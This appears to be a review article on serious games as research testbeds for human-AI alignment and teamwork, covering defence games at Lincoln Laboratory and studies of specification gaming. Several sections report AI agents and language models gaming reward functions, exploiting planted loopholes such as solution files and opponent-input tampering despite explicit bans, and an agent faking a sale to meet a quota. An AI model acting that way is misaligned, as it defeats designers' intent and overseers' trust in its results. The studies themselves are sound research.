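# Serious games as testbeds for human-AI alignment and human-machine teams

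## What serious games are and why alignment researchers use them

A serious game is a game built or adapted for a purpose other than entertainment, such as training, research or measurement. Armies, hospitals, schools and companies have used them for decades, mostly to teach. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers also use them because a computer game has explicit rules and a score, and can log every move. This lets researchers compare what a player did with what the designer wanted and with what the score rewarded. The player may be a person, an AI system or a mixed group. Games are therefore useful for studying alignment, the degree to which an AI system does what the people concerned want, as distinct from how capable it is. They are also useful for studying human-machine teams, in which at least one person and one AI system work on interdependent tasks toward a shared goal.

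### The term and its neighbours

Wilkinson's *A Brief History of Serious Games* traces the idea of using play for a purpose back to Plato. The term "serious games" in its present sense comes from Clark Abt, an American researcher who designed military training games during the Cold War and published *Serious Games* in 1970. According to the Serious Games Society's *origins of the serious game name* (2016), Abt meant games with an "explicit and carefully thought-out educational purpose" that people do not play mainly for amusement, though he thought they could still be entertaining. He included classroom exercises that used no computer.

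The narrower, digital meaning dates from 2002, when Ben Sawyer and David Rejeski published a white paper urging public bodies to borrow the video game industry's technology, and the US Army released *America's Army*, a shooting game it used for recruitment. Later definitions differ mainly in which purposes they include. Tripathi and Kapralos (2026), in *AI-Enabled Serious Games*, list learning, training and behaviour change. Coovert, Winner and colleagues (2017), in *Serious Games are a Serious Tool for Team Research*, added research, and most alignment work with games fits the definition only because of that addition.

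A simulation is a simplified but accurate working model of something real. A game is an artificial situation in which a player has to perform, often against an opponent. A flood model that runs by itself is a simulation but not a game, chess is a game that simulates almost nothing, and a flight trainer with missions and scores is both. Many serious games are also simulations. Both differ from gamification, a word that *Serious Games and AI* (Pérez, Castro and López, 2023) uses for adding game elements, such as points, to an activity that otherwise stays the same.

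Researchers also reuse games that studios made purely for fun, which become serious games only once somebody adapts them. *Toward Human-AI Alignment in Large-Scale Multi-Player Games* (2024) draws on more than 100,000 matches between people playing the Xbox combat game *Bleeding Edge* for fun. Reuse is common. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) reviewed 54 experiments on human-AI teams and found that 17 ran in commercial game environments. A commercial game offers a richer world than most laboratories could afford to build, but researchers may be unable to extract its data or add an AI player. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (Asiala, McCarthy and Huang, 2023) reports that one group working with the unmodified cooking game *Overcooked! 2* had to simulate the AI partner by hand.

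### Model, testbed, training platform

A game can model a real situation. Abt's T.E.M.P.E.R. (1961) let military officers study the Cold War as a worldwide conflict. The value of such a game depends on whether its countries respond to a move roughly as real countries would.

A testbed is a controlled task environment in which researchers can try different agents, teams or methods and measure them in the same way. In *Blocks World for Teams*, people and software agents collect coloured blocks from rooms and deliver them in a prescribed order as fast as they can. Each player sees the contents of a room only while inside it and can send only ready-made messages. The task's limited practical use is not a serious flaw in a testbed, as long as every team does the same task and is timed in the same way.

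Games also train people and AI systems. The US Air Force used *MONOPOLOGS*, a game the RAND Corporation built in 1955, to teach inventory managers. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) describes software that lets researchers train an agent in a small grid-based game and then have it play with human participants in a web browser.

MIT's Lincoln Laboratory has designed games to train operators, guide decisions on system requirements and evaluate new tools, according to the Lincoln Laboratory Journal (2019). A game's success in one of these roles is weak evidence that it will succeed in another. Coovert and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Traci Sitzmann in which trainees who used simulation games learned more than comparison groups overall, but less than groups whose ordinary teaching kept them active. Tripathi and Kapralos report that the evidence that skills transfer beyond training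 games is inconsistent, and that greater realism does not reliably improve learning.

### Intended, rewarded and typical behaviour

In a small invented game, the player works a night shift on a hospital ward with four beds in a row, the last in a side room. The player starts at bed one and has twelve turns, each spent either stepping to a neighbouring bed or pressing a button that records a check on the patient there. The designer wants every patient checked, and the player scores one point per recorded check.

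A player who follows the designer's intention walks along the row and back, pressing once at each stop, and finishes with six points and four patients seen. A player who stays at bed one and presses twelve times gets the highest score, twelve points, but the other three patients get no attention. Suppose a hundred people play. Most of them press twice at each bed, because they are unsure whether the first press registered, and turn back before the side room. They finish with eight points and three patients seen. The score ranks these three ways of playing in the wrong order, from fewest patients seen to most.

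So a game can record the behaviour the designer intended, the behaviour the score rewards, and the behaviour people typically show, including their errors and habits. An AI system's training determines which of these it learns. A system that learns to maximise the score will stay at bed one, while one that learns to imitate the hundred players will press twice and neglect the side room. Neither does what the designer wanted, though the first is more capable as measured by the game's score.

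The designer's intention isn't automatically the right standard either. Patients might prefer not to be woken six times a night, and then a system that did exactly what the designer wanted would still go against their wishes. Typical behaviour is sometimes evidence of a flaw in the game. If nearly everyone presses the button twice, it probably needs a light to show that the first press registered.

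Some researchers design games so that typical behaviour can vary. Pynadath (2015) describes one that gives players an explicit cooperative goal but also shows them how many resources they own and have won from the enemy, which implicitly encourages them to compete. Players can choose any mix of cooperation and competition. The designers then built software agents to simulate different hypotheses about what the players were doing.

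### States, actions and a reward

In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score, a game consists of states, actions, rules and a reward function. A state is the situation at one moment. In the ward game, it includes where the player stands, how many turns remain and which patients have been checked. An action is a move available to the player. The rules determine the next state from the current state and action, sometimes with an element of chance. The reward function, written R and also called the objective function, assigns a number to each action in each state, and the program tries to maximize the total. The designer's intention influences the program only as far as the designer has managed to write it into R.

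To make the gap measurable, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a set of games on grids of at most ten cells by ten. Each game has a second function, R*, which scores what the designers want and is never shown to the program. In one game, the program waters tomatoes by walking over them and earns reward for every plant that looks watered. If it steps into the cell that holds a bucket, the bucket covers its "head", and all the plants look watered while they dry out. Two learning algorithms of the time became good at collecting R across these games but did badly on R* wherever the two functions differed. Researchers use the term specification gaming for scoring well on the stated objective in a way its author did not want.

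The test can seem unfair because the program is not told about R*. Leike and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that designers of real safety-critical systems are likely to face the same situation, because an error-free reward function is nearly impossible to write for a complex task.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, repeated the exercise with language models, which received the grid as text and a list of moves but were not told the goal. In the tomato game, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 on the visible reward and 3.41 on the hidden one. A player who leaves the bucket alone gets the same score on both rewards, and Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on each.

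Their results on another grid are harder to interpret. In the boat race, a player earns reward for entering arrow tiles in the clockwise direction, while R* measures progress around the track. GPT-5-mini ended up stepping back and forth between two cells. Although this looks like gaming the score, at least part of the failure was a lack of skill, since the loop earned only 9.43 of visible reward, against 24.07 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which sailed proper laps. Not knowing the task matters too. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, a little over half the distance to the 48.42 that the "Thinking" model reached without that instruction.

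Learning a reward from judgements instead of writing it by hand does not eliminate reward hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a program that inferred its reward in a tomato game from 1,800 preferences between pairs of recorded runs. In many pairs, the preferred run had more visits to tomatoes. The program therefore assigned a positive reward to every entry into a tomato cell, and the resulting agent stayed at a single plant.

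### Learning from copies and learning from people

An AI system learning a multiplayer game needs partners or opponents to practise with. In self-play, these are copies of itself. This method needs no human players and can produce very strong agents, but copies trained together may develop habits that no outsider shares. In the ward game, for example, two copies might settle on the rule that whoever moves first takes the odd-numbered beds, which a human partner would have no way of knowing. Such conventions are central to *Cogs vs Clips*, a game from the company Softmax in which a team of agents receives one collective score and can communicate only by movement and visual emotes. Softmax presents success in the game as a sign that agents can infer one another's goals. A fixed code learned in training might also produce a good score, so researchers would need to test the agents with new teammates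 to tell which explanation is right.

In behaviour cloning, a researcher trains a model on records of human play to predict the action a person took in each recorded state. From the hundred ward players, the model would learn that someone who has just pressed once at a bed will probably press again. It predicts only what people tend to do next, without representing patients or points. When researchers use such a model in place of a person in experiments, it is called a human proxy. An agent can play thousands of practice games with a proxy, far more than any volunteer would play.

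The proxy is limited by the records it was built from, and it has little basis for choosing an action in a state that no recorded player reached. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) adds that human data are relatively costly to collect and that cloned players struggle to match the performance of agents trained in simulation. It also cites evidence that people prefer AI partners whose behaviour is predictable and transparent. The game's score does not measure this preference, so researchers also have to ask the players.

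### What games offer to team research

Psychologists who study teams had to choose between control and realism long before AI partners arrived. In the field they cannot control events, so they can easily mistake a coincidence for a cause. The laboratory gives them control, but its tasks tend to lack the realism of actual teamwork. Coovert and colleagues argue, mostly on practical grounds, that serious games ease this choice.

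The software can log each player's location and what happens to them, so measurement requires little extra work. It restores the same starting conditions for each team and can give each player different information, as in a real team of analysts where one member watches a satellite feed and another reads news reports. It saves the text chat, so the researcher has nothing to transcribe, and it can replay the session for a debriefing. Most importantly, it can prompt behaviour at a chosen time. In a search-and-rescue mission in the game *Distributed Dynamic Decision-Making*, the players drive separate vehicles and need not travel together. A timed message then reports a flash fire at a given location, with ten minutes to deal with it. Every team gets the same emergency, and the researcher can see who comes to help.

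Coovert and colleagues argue for a method but do not report an experiment. Their points about control and logging are hard to dispute. They also claim that games yield data of high internal and external validity, external validity being the extent to which a result found in the game holds outside it. Even a perfect log cannot establish that validity. A log can show that a player reached the fire after four minutes, but not whether the delay reflects poor cooperation, a confusing map or an unfamiliar keyboard. Coovert and colleagues acknowledge that designers must demonstrate the validity of what they measure. Doing so requires evidence from outside the log.

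Pérez and colleagues reviewed serious games as a tool for computational social science, the study of society through large data sets and computation. They are enthusiastic about the method but find that, with a few exceptions, academic experiments with serious games suffer from small, biased and heterogeneous datasets. In alignment work, a model of "typical" behaviour based on a small sample may describe only a few dozen individuals. If the sample is biased towards, for example, students who like video games, any agent that trains with a human proxy built on that sample will pick up their habits. Researchers also cannot simply pool results, because every game has its own rules and purposes. Pérez and colleagues expect that most games will need to be validated individually.

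Their main exception is the Moral Machine experiment, a gamified survey about dilemmas for self-driving cars that attracted a very large number of participants. Team data are scarcer because each result requires a session with several people. The 1,160 Minecraft games recorded for ASIST, a US research programme on AI that assists human teams, were the largest public dataset of human-AI teamwork at the time, according to ASU News' *Teaching AI about social intelligence through Minecraft* (2024). *Bleeding Edge* supplied nearly a hundred times as many matches, but the players had all chosen that particular game, and a larger sample doesn't correct that bias.

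### Classifying testbeds

Researchers who study teams of people and AI systems can choose from dozens of games. In 2023, Asiala and colleagues at the research company Sonalysts and Arizona State University proposed sorting these games along three dimensions. Interdependence is how much team members need one another's work to finish the task. Relevance is how directly the game's task carries over to the setting where people will use the results. Sophistication concerns the AI agents, particularly whether the testbed limits what they can do.

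They consider interdependence the most important, and it is also the best defined, because they could adopt a scale from older research on work groups. The table lists the scale's four levels, with examples as coded in Hughes and Habli's review.

| Step | How the work moves | Everyday example | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Members work separately, and the result is the sum of their efforts | Call centre | None of the 54 experiments |
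| Sequential | One member finishes a part and hands it on | Assembly line | The card game Hanabi |
| Reciprocal | Work passes back and forth between two members | Writer and editor | Overcooked |
| Intensive | All members work on the problem together, and anyone may deal with anyone | Surgical team | A Minecraft rescue with three people and one AI |

One author placed the games on this scale by judgement, and someone else might well call Hanabi reciprocal, since its players constantly give each other hints. A game's place on the scale can also depend on the version. The original *Blocks World for Teams* does not strictly require cooperation, because one player could probably fetch all the blocks alone, only more slowly. In a research version of Overcooked, the designers varied the kitchen layout to change how much the two cooks have to coordinate.

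Researchers can measure interdependence by asking team members about it. An earlier military study by Winfred Arthur and colleagues showed team members diagrams of the steps and had them pick the one that matched their work. Raters agreed closely, and tasks designed to need more teamwork received higher ratings. Still, the answers reflect how members think the work must flow, which may differ from how it actually flows. Asiala and colleagues found no comparable measure for relevance or sophistication and treat both as matters of judgement.

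The right combination of these properties depends on the research question. To learn what makes people trust an artificial teammate, a researcher needs high interdependence and capable agents but only moderate relevance, so an abstract game is enough. To evaluate a specific product for a specific command centre, a researcher should look for a game that is high on all three. For its planned general research on military teams, Sonalysts asked for high interdependence and at least moderately sophisticated agents, and gave relevance less weight.

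Existing experiments cover some kinds of human-AI team much better than others. Hughes and Habli found the sequential, reciprocal and intensive steps in fairly equal numbers, but 34 of the studies paired one person with one AI system, and teams with several people had only one AI. They doubt that findings transfer freely between studies that share little beyond the label "human-AI team". A result from two people taking turns at a card game may not hold for a team of four in a rescue game, and neither result may hold in a hospital or a cockpit.

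## Lincoln Laboratory's defence games: measuring how people decide

MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that works mainly on US national security, builds games largely to study the people who play them. In *Rapid-Play Serious Games for Technology Triage*, Seater (2019) calls a game "a sensor for measuring human decision making".

The laboratory's missile defence games go back to 1963. Lewis and Tabaczynski (2019), in *The Role of Serious Games in Ballistic Missile Defense*, describe opposing teams that played with pencil and paper for several days while umpires carried their moves between rooms. The games lapsed after about four years and resumed on computers in 2001. This time the laboratory wanted to learn how experts used sensor readings to tell a warhead from the harmless objects flying alongside it, so that engineers could build the same reasoning into automated systems. Each team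 of experts first drew its strategy as a flow chart. The next day the attackers could use countermeasures, and an observer noted every change the defenders made to their plan. By 2007 the players also had software that estimated which objects were lethal, with a level of confidence, and the observers watched how they used it. Lewis and Tabaczynski give no figures on how well the experts or the software identified warheads.

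### Three applications

In *Game-Based Human-System Analysis for National Security R&D*, Daggett, Dasey and colleagues (2019) divide the games built since 2001 into three groups by application. One group teaches through experience, for situations that are rare or too dangerous to rehearse. These games cover a small part of a problem in a few minutes, so a player can repeat it many times in one sitting. One of them, *NASPlay*, trains air traffic managers. In their paper *NASPlay*, Reynolds, Soulliard and DeLaura (2019) explain that the US controllers hired after the mass dismissals of 1981 were retiring, and that most of the remaining managers had five years' experience or less.

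Another application is exploring concepts and requirements, which means finding out, before anyone builds a new technology, what it would have to do. Simply asking future users works badly, because experts tend to think in concrete cases and nobody has experience with equipment that does not exist yet.

The laboratory also uses games to develop and evaluate tools. Researchers put a prototype in a game, watch people solve problems with it, redesign it and repeat. In MIT News' *Taking games seriously*, Timothy Dasey of the laboratory said of such games, "They let us see what decision makers do with our technology."

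*Serious Games for Collaborative Dark Network Discovery* (Daggett, Hannon and colleagues, 2019) describes games in which teams search simulated aerial video of an African city for the hideouts of a bombing network. In one version, the software automatically added search results to the team's shared diagram of the network. Players could no longer tell their own entries from the software's, and they went back to using the whiteboard. The designers then required players to approve each addition by the software, and several winning teams came to rely only on the diagram. Over three successive versions of the tools, the average number of live video feeds in use rose from 1.3 to 2.9 to 4.8, out of a possible eight. These figures come from different games, so differences between teams may account for part of the rise.

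### HIVELET: buying technology that does not exist

HIVELET (Human-Interactive Virtual Exploration for Low-Burden Evaluation of Technologies) is a method for choosing among imagined technologies. Seater describes its use in studying how a small drone would change the way an infantry squad works. In the game, the player has to find a crashed military aircraft in a hostile city and bring back its data. The simulated city covers about half a square mile and contains groups of 20 to 50 civilians and 10 to 20 enemy soldiers, some dressed exactly like the civilians.

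Before each mission, the player sees a list of 29 capabilities and upgrades, such as a drone camera, a heat sensor or robot arms for the drone, each with a random price. The player may buy any number of them, but the game deducts their prices from the mission score, which cannot exceed 1,000. After a mission of a few minutes, the player returns to the list, which has new prices, and can repeat the earlier selection, adjust it or try a different one.

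The random prices let researchers estimate what each item is worth to a player. If someone buys the camera whenever it costs 150 points or less and never when it costs 250 or more, its value to that player lies between those prices. Players gain nothing by pretending to value it less, because their choices don't affect the price. This reasoning holds only if players want a high score and have learned how the equipment helps them, and Seater looked for evidence of both. After an hour of training, participants played for another hour and completed between 3 and 15 missions. Scores levelled off among those who completed at least ten, and the other participants' scores seemed to be approaching a plateau. Players who faced a higher penalty for coming under fire behaved more cautiously and bought equipment that suited this caution, although no real prize was at stake.

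Players bought the most popular item 142 times and the least popular one twice. They valued long-range radio sensors on the drone but found short-range ones almost useless, which gives engineers a minimum specification. They rarely bought heat sensors, which surprised the researchers because these sensors reveal where enemy soldiers are. The players explained that the best strategy was to fly the whole mission with the drone and never enter the city on foot, so the soldiers' positions hardly mattered.

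Seater treats the drone-only mission as a discovery about future tactics. It may be one, but a real city might stop a drone in ways that the simulated city did not, and the purchase records cannot show whether it would. He trusts the players' judgements only for the mission as modelled, and only if the scoring is correctly calibrated. That calibration is difficult. The penalty experiment showed that a designer can make players more or less cautious by changing a number, but not which number would make them as cautious as a soldier who might be killed.

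The items players preferred also tended to go with higher scores. Seater calls this correlation weak because he had little data, and he does not report how many people took part.

### Strike Group Defender: learning from players

*Strike Group Defender* grew out of a 2013 missile defence game, which the US Office of Naval Research wanted to turn into a training tool for sailors. As Jones, Gombolay and colleagues (2019) describe it, the player defends one or more ships against cruise missiles, the fastest of which can hit less than a minute after they appear over the horizon. Some countermeasures destroy missiles and others mislead them. A flare, for example, draws away a heat-seeking missile. Five countermeasures can be matched to five missiles in more than 100 ways, few of which may save the ship. The player must also keep some countermeasures in reserve, because more missiles may follow.

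The training is meant partly to build sailors' trust in decoys and jammers. These can seem arcane, and sailors may fall back on older, more familiar weapons, so the game shows them how the new systems work. In Route Fifty's *Think fast* (2015), Reed Jensen, one of the developers, said that novices had grasped the basics of using decoys after a few minutes of play. Jones and colleagues also report favourable comments from players and several awards, but they do not report measuring whether sailors defend ships better after playing.

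To collect data for machine learning, the laboratory held a tournament for its own staff, with a cash prize. The 140 players completed nearly 3,000 games, about 100 hours in all, and the software recorded every action.

Jones and colleagues first looked for types of player. They described each player by eight numbers, including the share of games quit, the number of different tutorials tried and the average time spent on pause. A clustering algorithm treated these numbers as coordinates and placed *k* centres among the players to keep the total distance between players and their nearest centres small. Adding centres always shortens that distance, so the researchers also measured how well the clusters separated. For each player this measure is (*b* − *a*)/max(*a*, *b*), where *a* is the distance to the other members of the player's own cluster and *b* is the distance to the members of the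 next-closest cluster. It approaches 1 when clusters are tight and far apart.

The analysis sorted the players into four types. The 16 players in the best group averaged 78 points, while the other three groups, 28 players in all, averaged between 56 and 58. Players in the best group often abandoned a game that was going badly and started again at once, correcting the mistake. Jones and colleagues suggest that lesson plans could encourage this style in everyone. It is probably a good way to practise, but a ship's crew under attack cannot start again, and a player who does well on the fifth attempt may not do well on the first.

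They then clustered the tactics, using a method that represents each cluster by a game somebody played. Averaging would have been misleading because a decoy straight ahead might not work even if one player succeeded with a decoy to the left and another with a decoy to the right. The most effective tactic, which players called the Iron Triangle, was to surround the ship with long-lasting decoys, leaving the player free to deal with whatever got past them. The least effective was to launch everything continuously.

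A third analysis modelled the order in which players chose tutorials and missions, separately for the top and bottom halves of the field. In the model of the stronger half, players went from the basic tutorial straight to hard missions, while in the model of the weaker half they circled among tutorials. The stronger players' sequence is not necessarily a better lesson plan because, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge, it may merely reflect ability. Strong players can do well without the further tutorials, but a weak player who skipped them might learn less.

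Matthew Gombolay and colleagues trained a model to imitate how individual players assigned weapons to threats, a method related to behaviour cloning. Such a model could remind overloaded players what they would normally do. It could also act as an opponent that exploits a player's weaknesses, or as a teammate that takes over actions the player tends to neglect. The reminders would reproduce the player's usual behaviour, including errors. To act as a teammate, the model would also need a way to identify where that behaviour falls short. Jones and colleagues give no figure for how accurately the model imitated players. The tournament data also came entirely from laboratory employees, many of whom had no experience of ship defence, so a model of their habits may not fit sailors.

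### Logs, eye trackers and speech badges

The laboratory measured behaviour most closely in the bombing-network game, which more than 400 people in over 80 teams have played. The software logs once a second which part of the map and which moment of the scenario a player has on screen. Because the designers know where every hideout is, they can calculate how much of the relevant evidence a team has looked at. An eye tracker records where on the screen the player looks, and researchers estimate mental effort from pupil width. Each player also wears a badge that records who speaks to whom, when and for how long, but not what they say. Researchers also ask the players what they think happened and why.

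These measurements can distinguish failures that look the same in the final score. In one contest between four teams, the eventual winners had marked every site in the network but were confident enough to act on only 30 percent of them, so their difficulty was in deciding rather than finding the sites.

Daggett, Hannon and colleagues then analysed 71 teams, 15 of which had worn badges. Teams that made more use of the software's functions found more sites, and teams that looked at more of the relevant evidence scored higher. Teams that talked more saw more of the evidence and made better decisions about the hardest sites. How central individual players were to the conversation had no significant association with performance. The researchers do not report effect sizes, and the direction of cause is unclear, since a team that finds more also has more to talk about.

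Experimental design matters as much as the instruments. Daggett, Dasey and colleagues recommend limiting the number of variables and player options, guarding against bias in training and moderation, and balancing the length of play against the data it yields. Some early sessions of the network game took eight hours. For later experiments the designers halved the scenario, standardised the training and replaced fragmentary vehicle tracks with complete ones. More teams could then play under the same conditions, but they no longer had to cope with the gaps found in real tracking data.

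In *Cyber Red/Blue*, players defend a simulated computer network against malicious email. Crabtree and Orr (2019), in *Cyber Red/Blue and Gamified Military Cyberspace Operations*, found that players spent most of their time working out what was going on and decided quickly once they knew, though they do not say how much time. Players searched real logs with a mock-up of a search tool, so some of the delay may have come from the tool, which makes the record of play hard to interpret. Crabtree and Orr warn that invented tools can teach players the wrong lesson, and recommend building the real ones into the game.

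### Gaming the game

People who want to win a game will use whatever its rules allow. Daggett, Dasey and colleagues call behaviour "gaming the game" when researchers can't trust it because it comes from the scoring rules, resource limits or range of permitted decisions. It is the human counterpart of specification gaming. In the network game, teams recommend one of three actions for each site, and the designers chose the point values partly to prevent this.

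| Action | Hideout or weapons store | Place of passing activity by the network | Unrelated site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | +4 | −2 | −2 |
| Keep under surveillance | +2 | +1 | −1 |
| No action | −1 | 0 | 0 |

If a team's list has three hideouts, three places of passing activity and six unrelated sites, perfect decisions earn 15 points. A team that could not tell the sites apart could assault all twelve and earn 12 points if mistakes carried no penalty. Under the actual rules, it would finish with −6.

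The penalties remove the crudest strategy, but they do not make every high-scoring decision sensible. Suppose a site has probability *p* of being a hideout and is otherwise unrelated. An assault then earns 6*p* − 2 points on average and surveillance earns 3*p* − 1, so assault is better whenever *p* is above one third. A team playing for points should therefore storm some buildings that are probably unrelated. A researcher who saw teams do this could not conclude that they would be equally aggressive in a real city.

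Resource limits also affect behaviour. When every player in the network game had a computer, the players failed to organise as a team. When there was one computer fewer than players, one person usually took the lead while the others searched. This makes the game convenient for studying leadership, but it cannot show that analysts form hierarchies of their own accord.

Designers have other remedies besides penalties. *Strike Group Defender* can randomise the timing and direction of attacks so players cannot just memorise the answers. HIVELET's pricing removes the advantage of a dishonest bid. Designers also try to make a game's rules fit what experienced users know about their work, and they can ask players why they acted as they did, as Seater's team did about the heat sensors.

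### Transparency and trust in AI systems

In 2019 Daggett, Dasey and colleagues proposed using games to study how an AI system can show users what it is doing on their behalf, and how it can earn trust that matches its reliability. They also expected people and AI to complement each other in games with very many possible strategies, with people spotting the promising ones and the AI refining them. *Strike Group Defender* could be used to study trust, because the software can send a player advice during a battle and record whether the player takes it. To find out whether the trust is justified, researchers would need to include some bad advice and see whether players reject it. Jones and colleagues present such studies as future work. The laboratory has since studied AI partners in the card game Hanabi and built a tool for reviewing team missions in Minecraft. Outside games, its *Human-AI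 mission debrief enters Air Force through ARCADE* describes an AI assistant for debriefing pilots who fly with uncrewed aircraft.

The US Air Force has recently run similar exercises with working AI tools. According to Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*, machines in an August 2025 trial produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams of people alone. Neither figure measures whether the recommendations were good, and a commander with 30 times as many options has more to check. A two-week successor followed in Las Vegas in May 2026. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes an Air Force colonel who saw it as showing that diverse AI tools can work together to speed up attacks.

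Parakh and Feigh (2026), at the Georgia Institute of Technology, used a game to study a question closer to the laboratory's 2019 proposal. Participants worked with several AI agents on a task in which results were delayed and each decision changed the situation for the next. People adjusted their behaviour differently after gains than after losses. If the same holds for trust, an AI teammate that is usually right could lose a person's confidence after one unlucky outcome. Researchers could use a game with a complete log to see when that happened.

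## CoastRunners, BASALT and an ethics game: where an AI's objective comes from

Lincoln Laboratory's designers wrote their scoring rules for people, and they could ask a player afterwards why a team had stormed a building. For a reinforcement learning program, much depends on where the reward function comes from. Someone can write it by hand, or a program can estimate it from human demonstrations and choices. Some researchers also use serious games to find out what people value before anyone builds a system meant to respect those values.

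### A score written for human players

In the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, most people think the aim is to finish the course quickly, ahead of the other boats. But players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not by making progress around it. The AI company OpenAI included the game in an internal benchmark for learning programs, assuming that a high score would mean a well-run race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Although it kept catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way, and never finished the race, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

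A boat can score more by looping than by finishing, as an example with invented numbers shows. A race lasts at most 100 seconds, and the course has 20 targets worth 100 points each. A boat that hits them all and crosses the line as time runs out earns 2,000 points. A second boat reaches the lagoon after 20 seconds with 300 points and circles there until the race ends. Each circle takes ten seconds and earns 300 points, so the boat makes eight circles in the remaining 80 seconds and ends with 300 + 8 × 300 = 2,700 points. Circling the lagoon earns 30 points a second, compared with about 21 for completing the rest of the course.

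A finishing bonus of more than 700 points would make the race worth completing, but only because of the time limit. Without a time limit, the circling boat would make up 700 points within three more circles and eventually earn more than any fixed bonus.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, treat the points for targets as reward shaping, which gives an agent smaller rewards on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. Shaping can change which behaviour is best unless the rewards are "potential-based". This means that the designer attaches a number to each state, such as the distance covered along the course, and the agent receives the change in that number at each step. A boat that circles back to where it started then gains nothing overall, because the losses from moving back cancel the gains from moving forward.

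The makers of CoastRunners, not OpenAI, designed its scoring system. It was meant for people who already wanted to win the race, so the points didn't have to give them a reason to finish.

Whether the agent failed depends on what the researcher wanted from it. Krakovna and colleagues point out that someone testing whether an algorithm can maximise a score should welcome the loop as a clever solution. For someone who wants a boat race, this cleverness is a problem, and it may get worse as algorithms improve, because a weaker algorithm might never discover the lagoon.

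### Specification gaming in language models

Researchers have mostly found such loopholes by accident, after an agent used them. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted them on purpose in 21 text games, including Wordle and Battleship. Besides making moves, the language model playing the game can list and open files. One of these files may contain the solution, or source code with an exploitable bug. In some two-player games, the model can read the opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent sees. Software detects each exploit, so nobody has to read the transcripts.

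Twelve models played each game in five runs of three games. On average, a model used a loophole in 17.2 percent of runs, from 8.5 percent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 percent for Grok-4.1-fast. Models exploited bugs in 34.8 percent of runs but tampered with the opponent's input in only 3.8 percent. In separate experiments with five models, harder puzzles generally led to more hacking, and an explicit ban reduced hacking but did not eliminate it. Telling a model that it would be replaced if it lost made little difference, though the Claude and Gemini models hacked less when told this.

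The rates probably include some innocent behaviour. The software counts any reading of the solution file as a hack, even if the model was only looking through the folder. The basic instructions also gave the rules of the game without mentioning files. The hacking that remained under an explicit ban is stronger evidence, since the model had been clearly told what the designers wanted.

Outside games, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested models in eight office, coding and quiz settings. In one, a sales agent that is short of its quota can reach it by recording an invalid sale. They compared four openly available models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. After training, all four gamed their instructions more often, by 32 to 170 percent. Part of this increase reflects greater skill,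 because some of the models could not get far enough in the harder settings to cheat before this training.

More training on the same reward doesn't solve the problem either. Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward of their grid games. The visible score rose, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell. The models were competent enough at the start to find a rewarding strategy quickly, and they settled on it before trying the safe one.

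Even a hidden score can be misleading. In a game about whether an agent avoids being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking did very well on the hidden measure, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile that interrupts it for an item to collect and walked onto it.

Some researchers try to repair written rewards automatically. *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (2025) describes a language model that repeatedly adjusts an agent's reward function to bring its behaviour closer to what a game designer has specified. The designer doesn't have to tune the numbers, but someone still has to describe the behaviour well enough to tell whether the agent shows it.

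### BASALT: tasks without a reward function

*The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) argues that a reward function is only evidence of what its designers want, and may be wrong or incomplete. The basic mistake, it argues, is to treat the function as a complete definition of what they want. The competition therefore gave entrants tasks described in plain English and no reward function.

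BASALT uses Minecraft, a game in which players explore and build in a world made of blocks, because people pursue many different goals in it. In a simpler game, the environment may reveal the goal. Many Atari games, for example, end or get stuck when the player makes the wrong moves, and agents trained only to seek novelty tend to score well in them without ever receiving a reward. A method for learning from people could seem to work in such a game even if it had learned little from them.

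The competition had four tasks. One was to find a natural cave without digging down to it, and another was to build a beautiful waterfall and take a scenic picture of it. The other two were set in a village, which the agent had to leave unharmed while it penned at least two animals of the same kind beside a house or built a new house in the local style. A program can easily count blocks, but no one knows how to write a formula for "beautiful" or "in the style of the village".

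Entrants received recordings of people doing the tasks. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes the published collection, which contains 13,928 videos totalling 361 hours. It records what the player saw and which keys and mouse movements they used, 20 times a second. The reported success rate is 95 percent, but a recording counts as a success if the player chose to end it instead of dying or running out of time, so the rate doesn't measure the quality of the result, such as whether a player's waterfall was beautiful. The organisers also supplied a simple baseline agent trained by behaviour cloning.

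For each comparison, a person read the task description, watched videos of two agents attempting the task in the same world, and decided which had done better or declared a draw. TrueSkill, a rating system much like those used in chess, turned these results into a skill estimate *x* for each agent. To combine the tasks, the organisers converted each estimate to (*x* − *μ*)/max(*σ*, 1), where *μ* is the average and *σ* the standard deviation for that task. The lower limit of 1 stops tiny differences from counting heavily when all the agents are about equally bad. A score of zero means average for the group, so scores from different years are not comparable.

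*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for 2022, when 65 judges made 3,049 valid comparisons.

| Task | Time limit | Best team | Cloned baseline | Two expert players | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 3 minutes | 0.56 | −0.43 | 1.94 and 2.52 | 28% |
| Waterfall | 5 minutes | 1.21 | −0.23 | 1.94 and 2.42 | 31% |
| Animal pen | 5 minutes | 0.28 | −0.19 | 2.52 and 2.46 | 44% |
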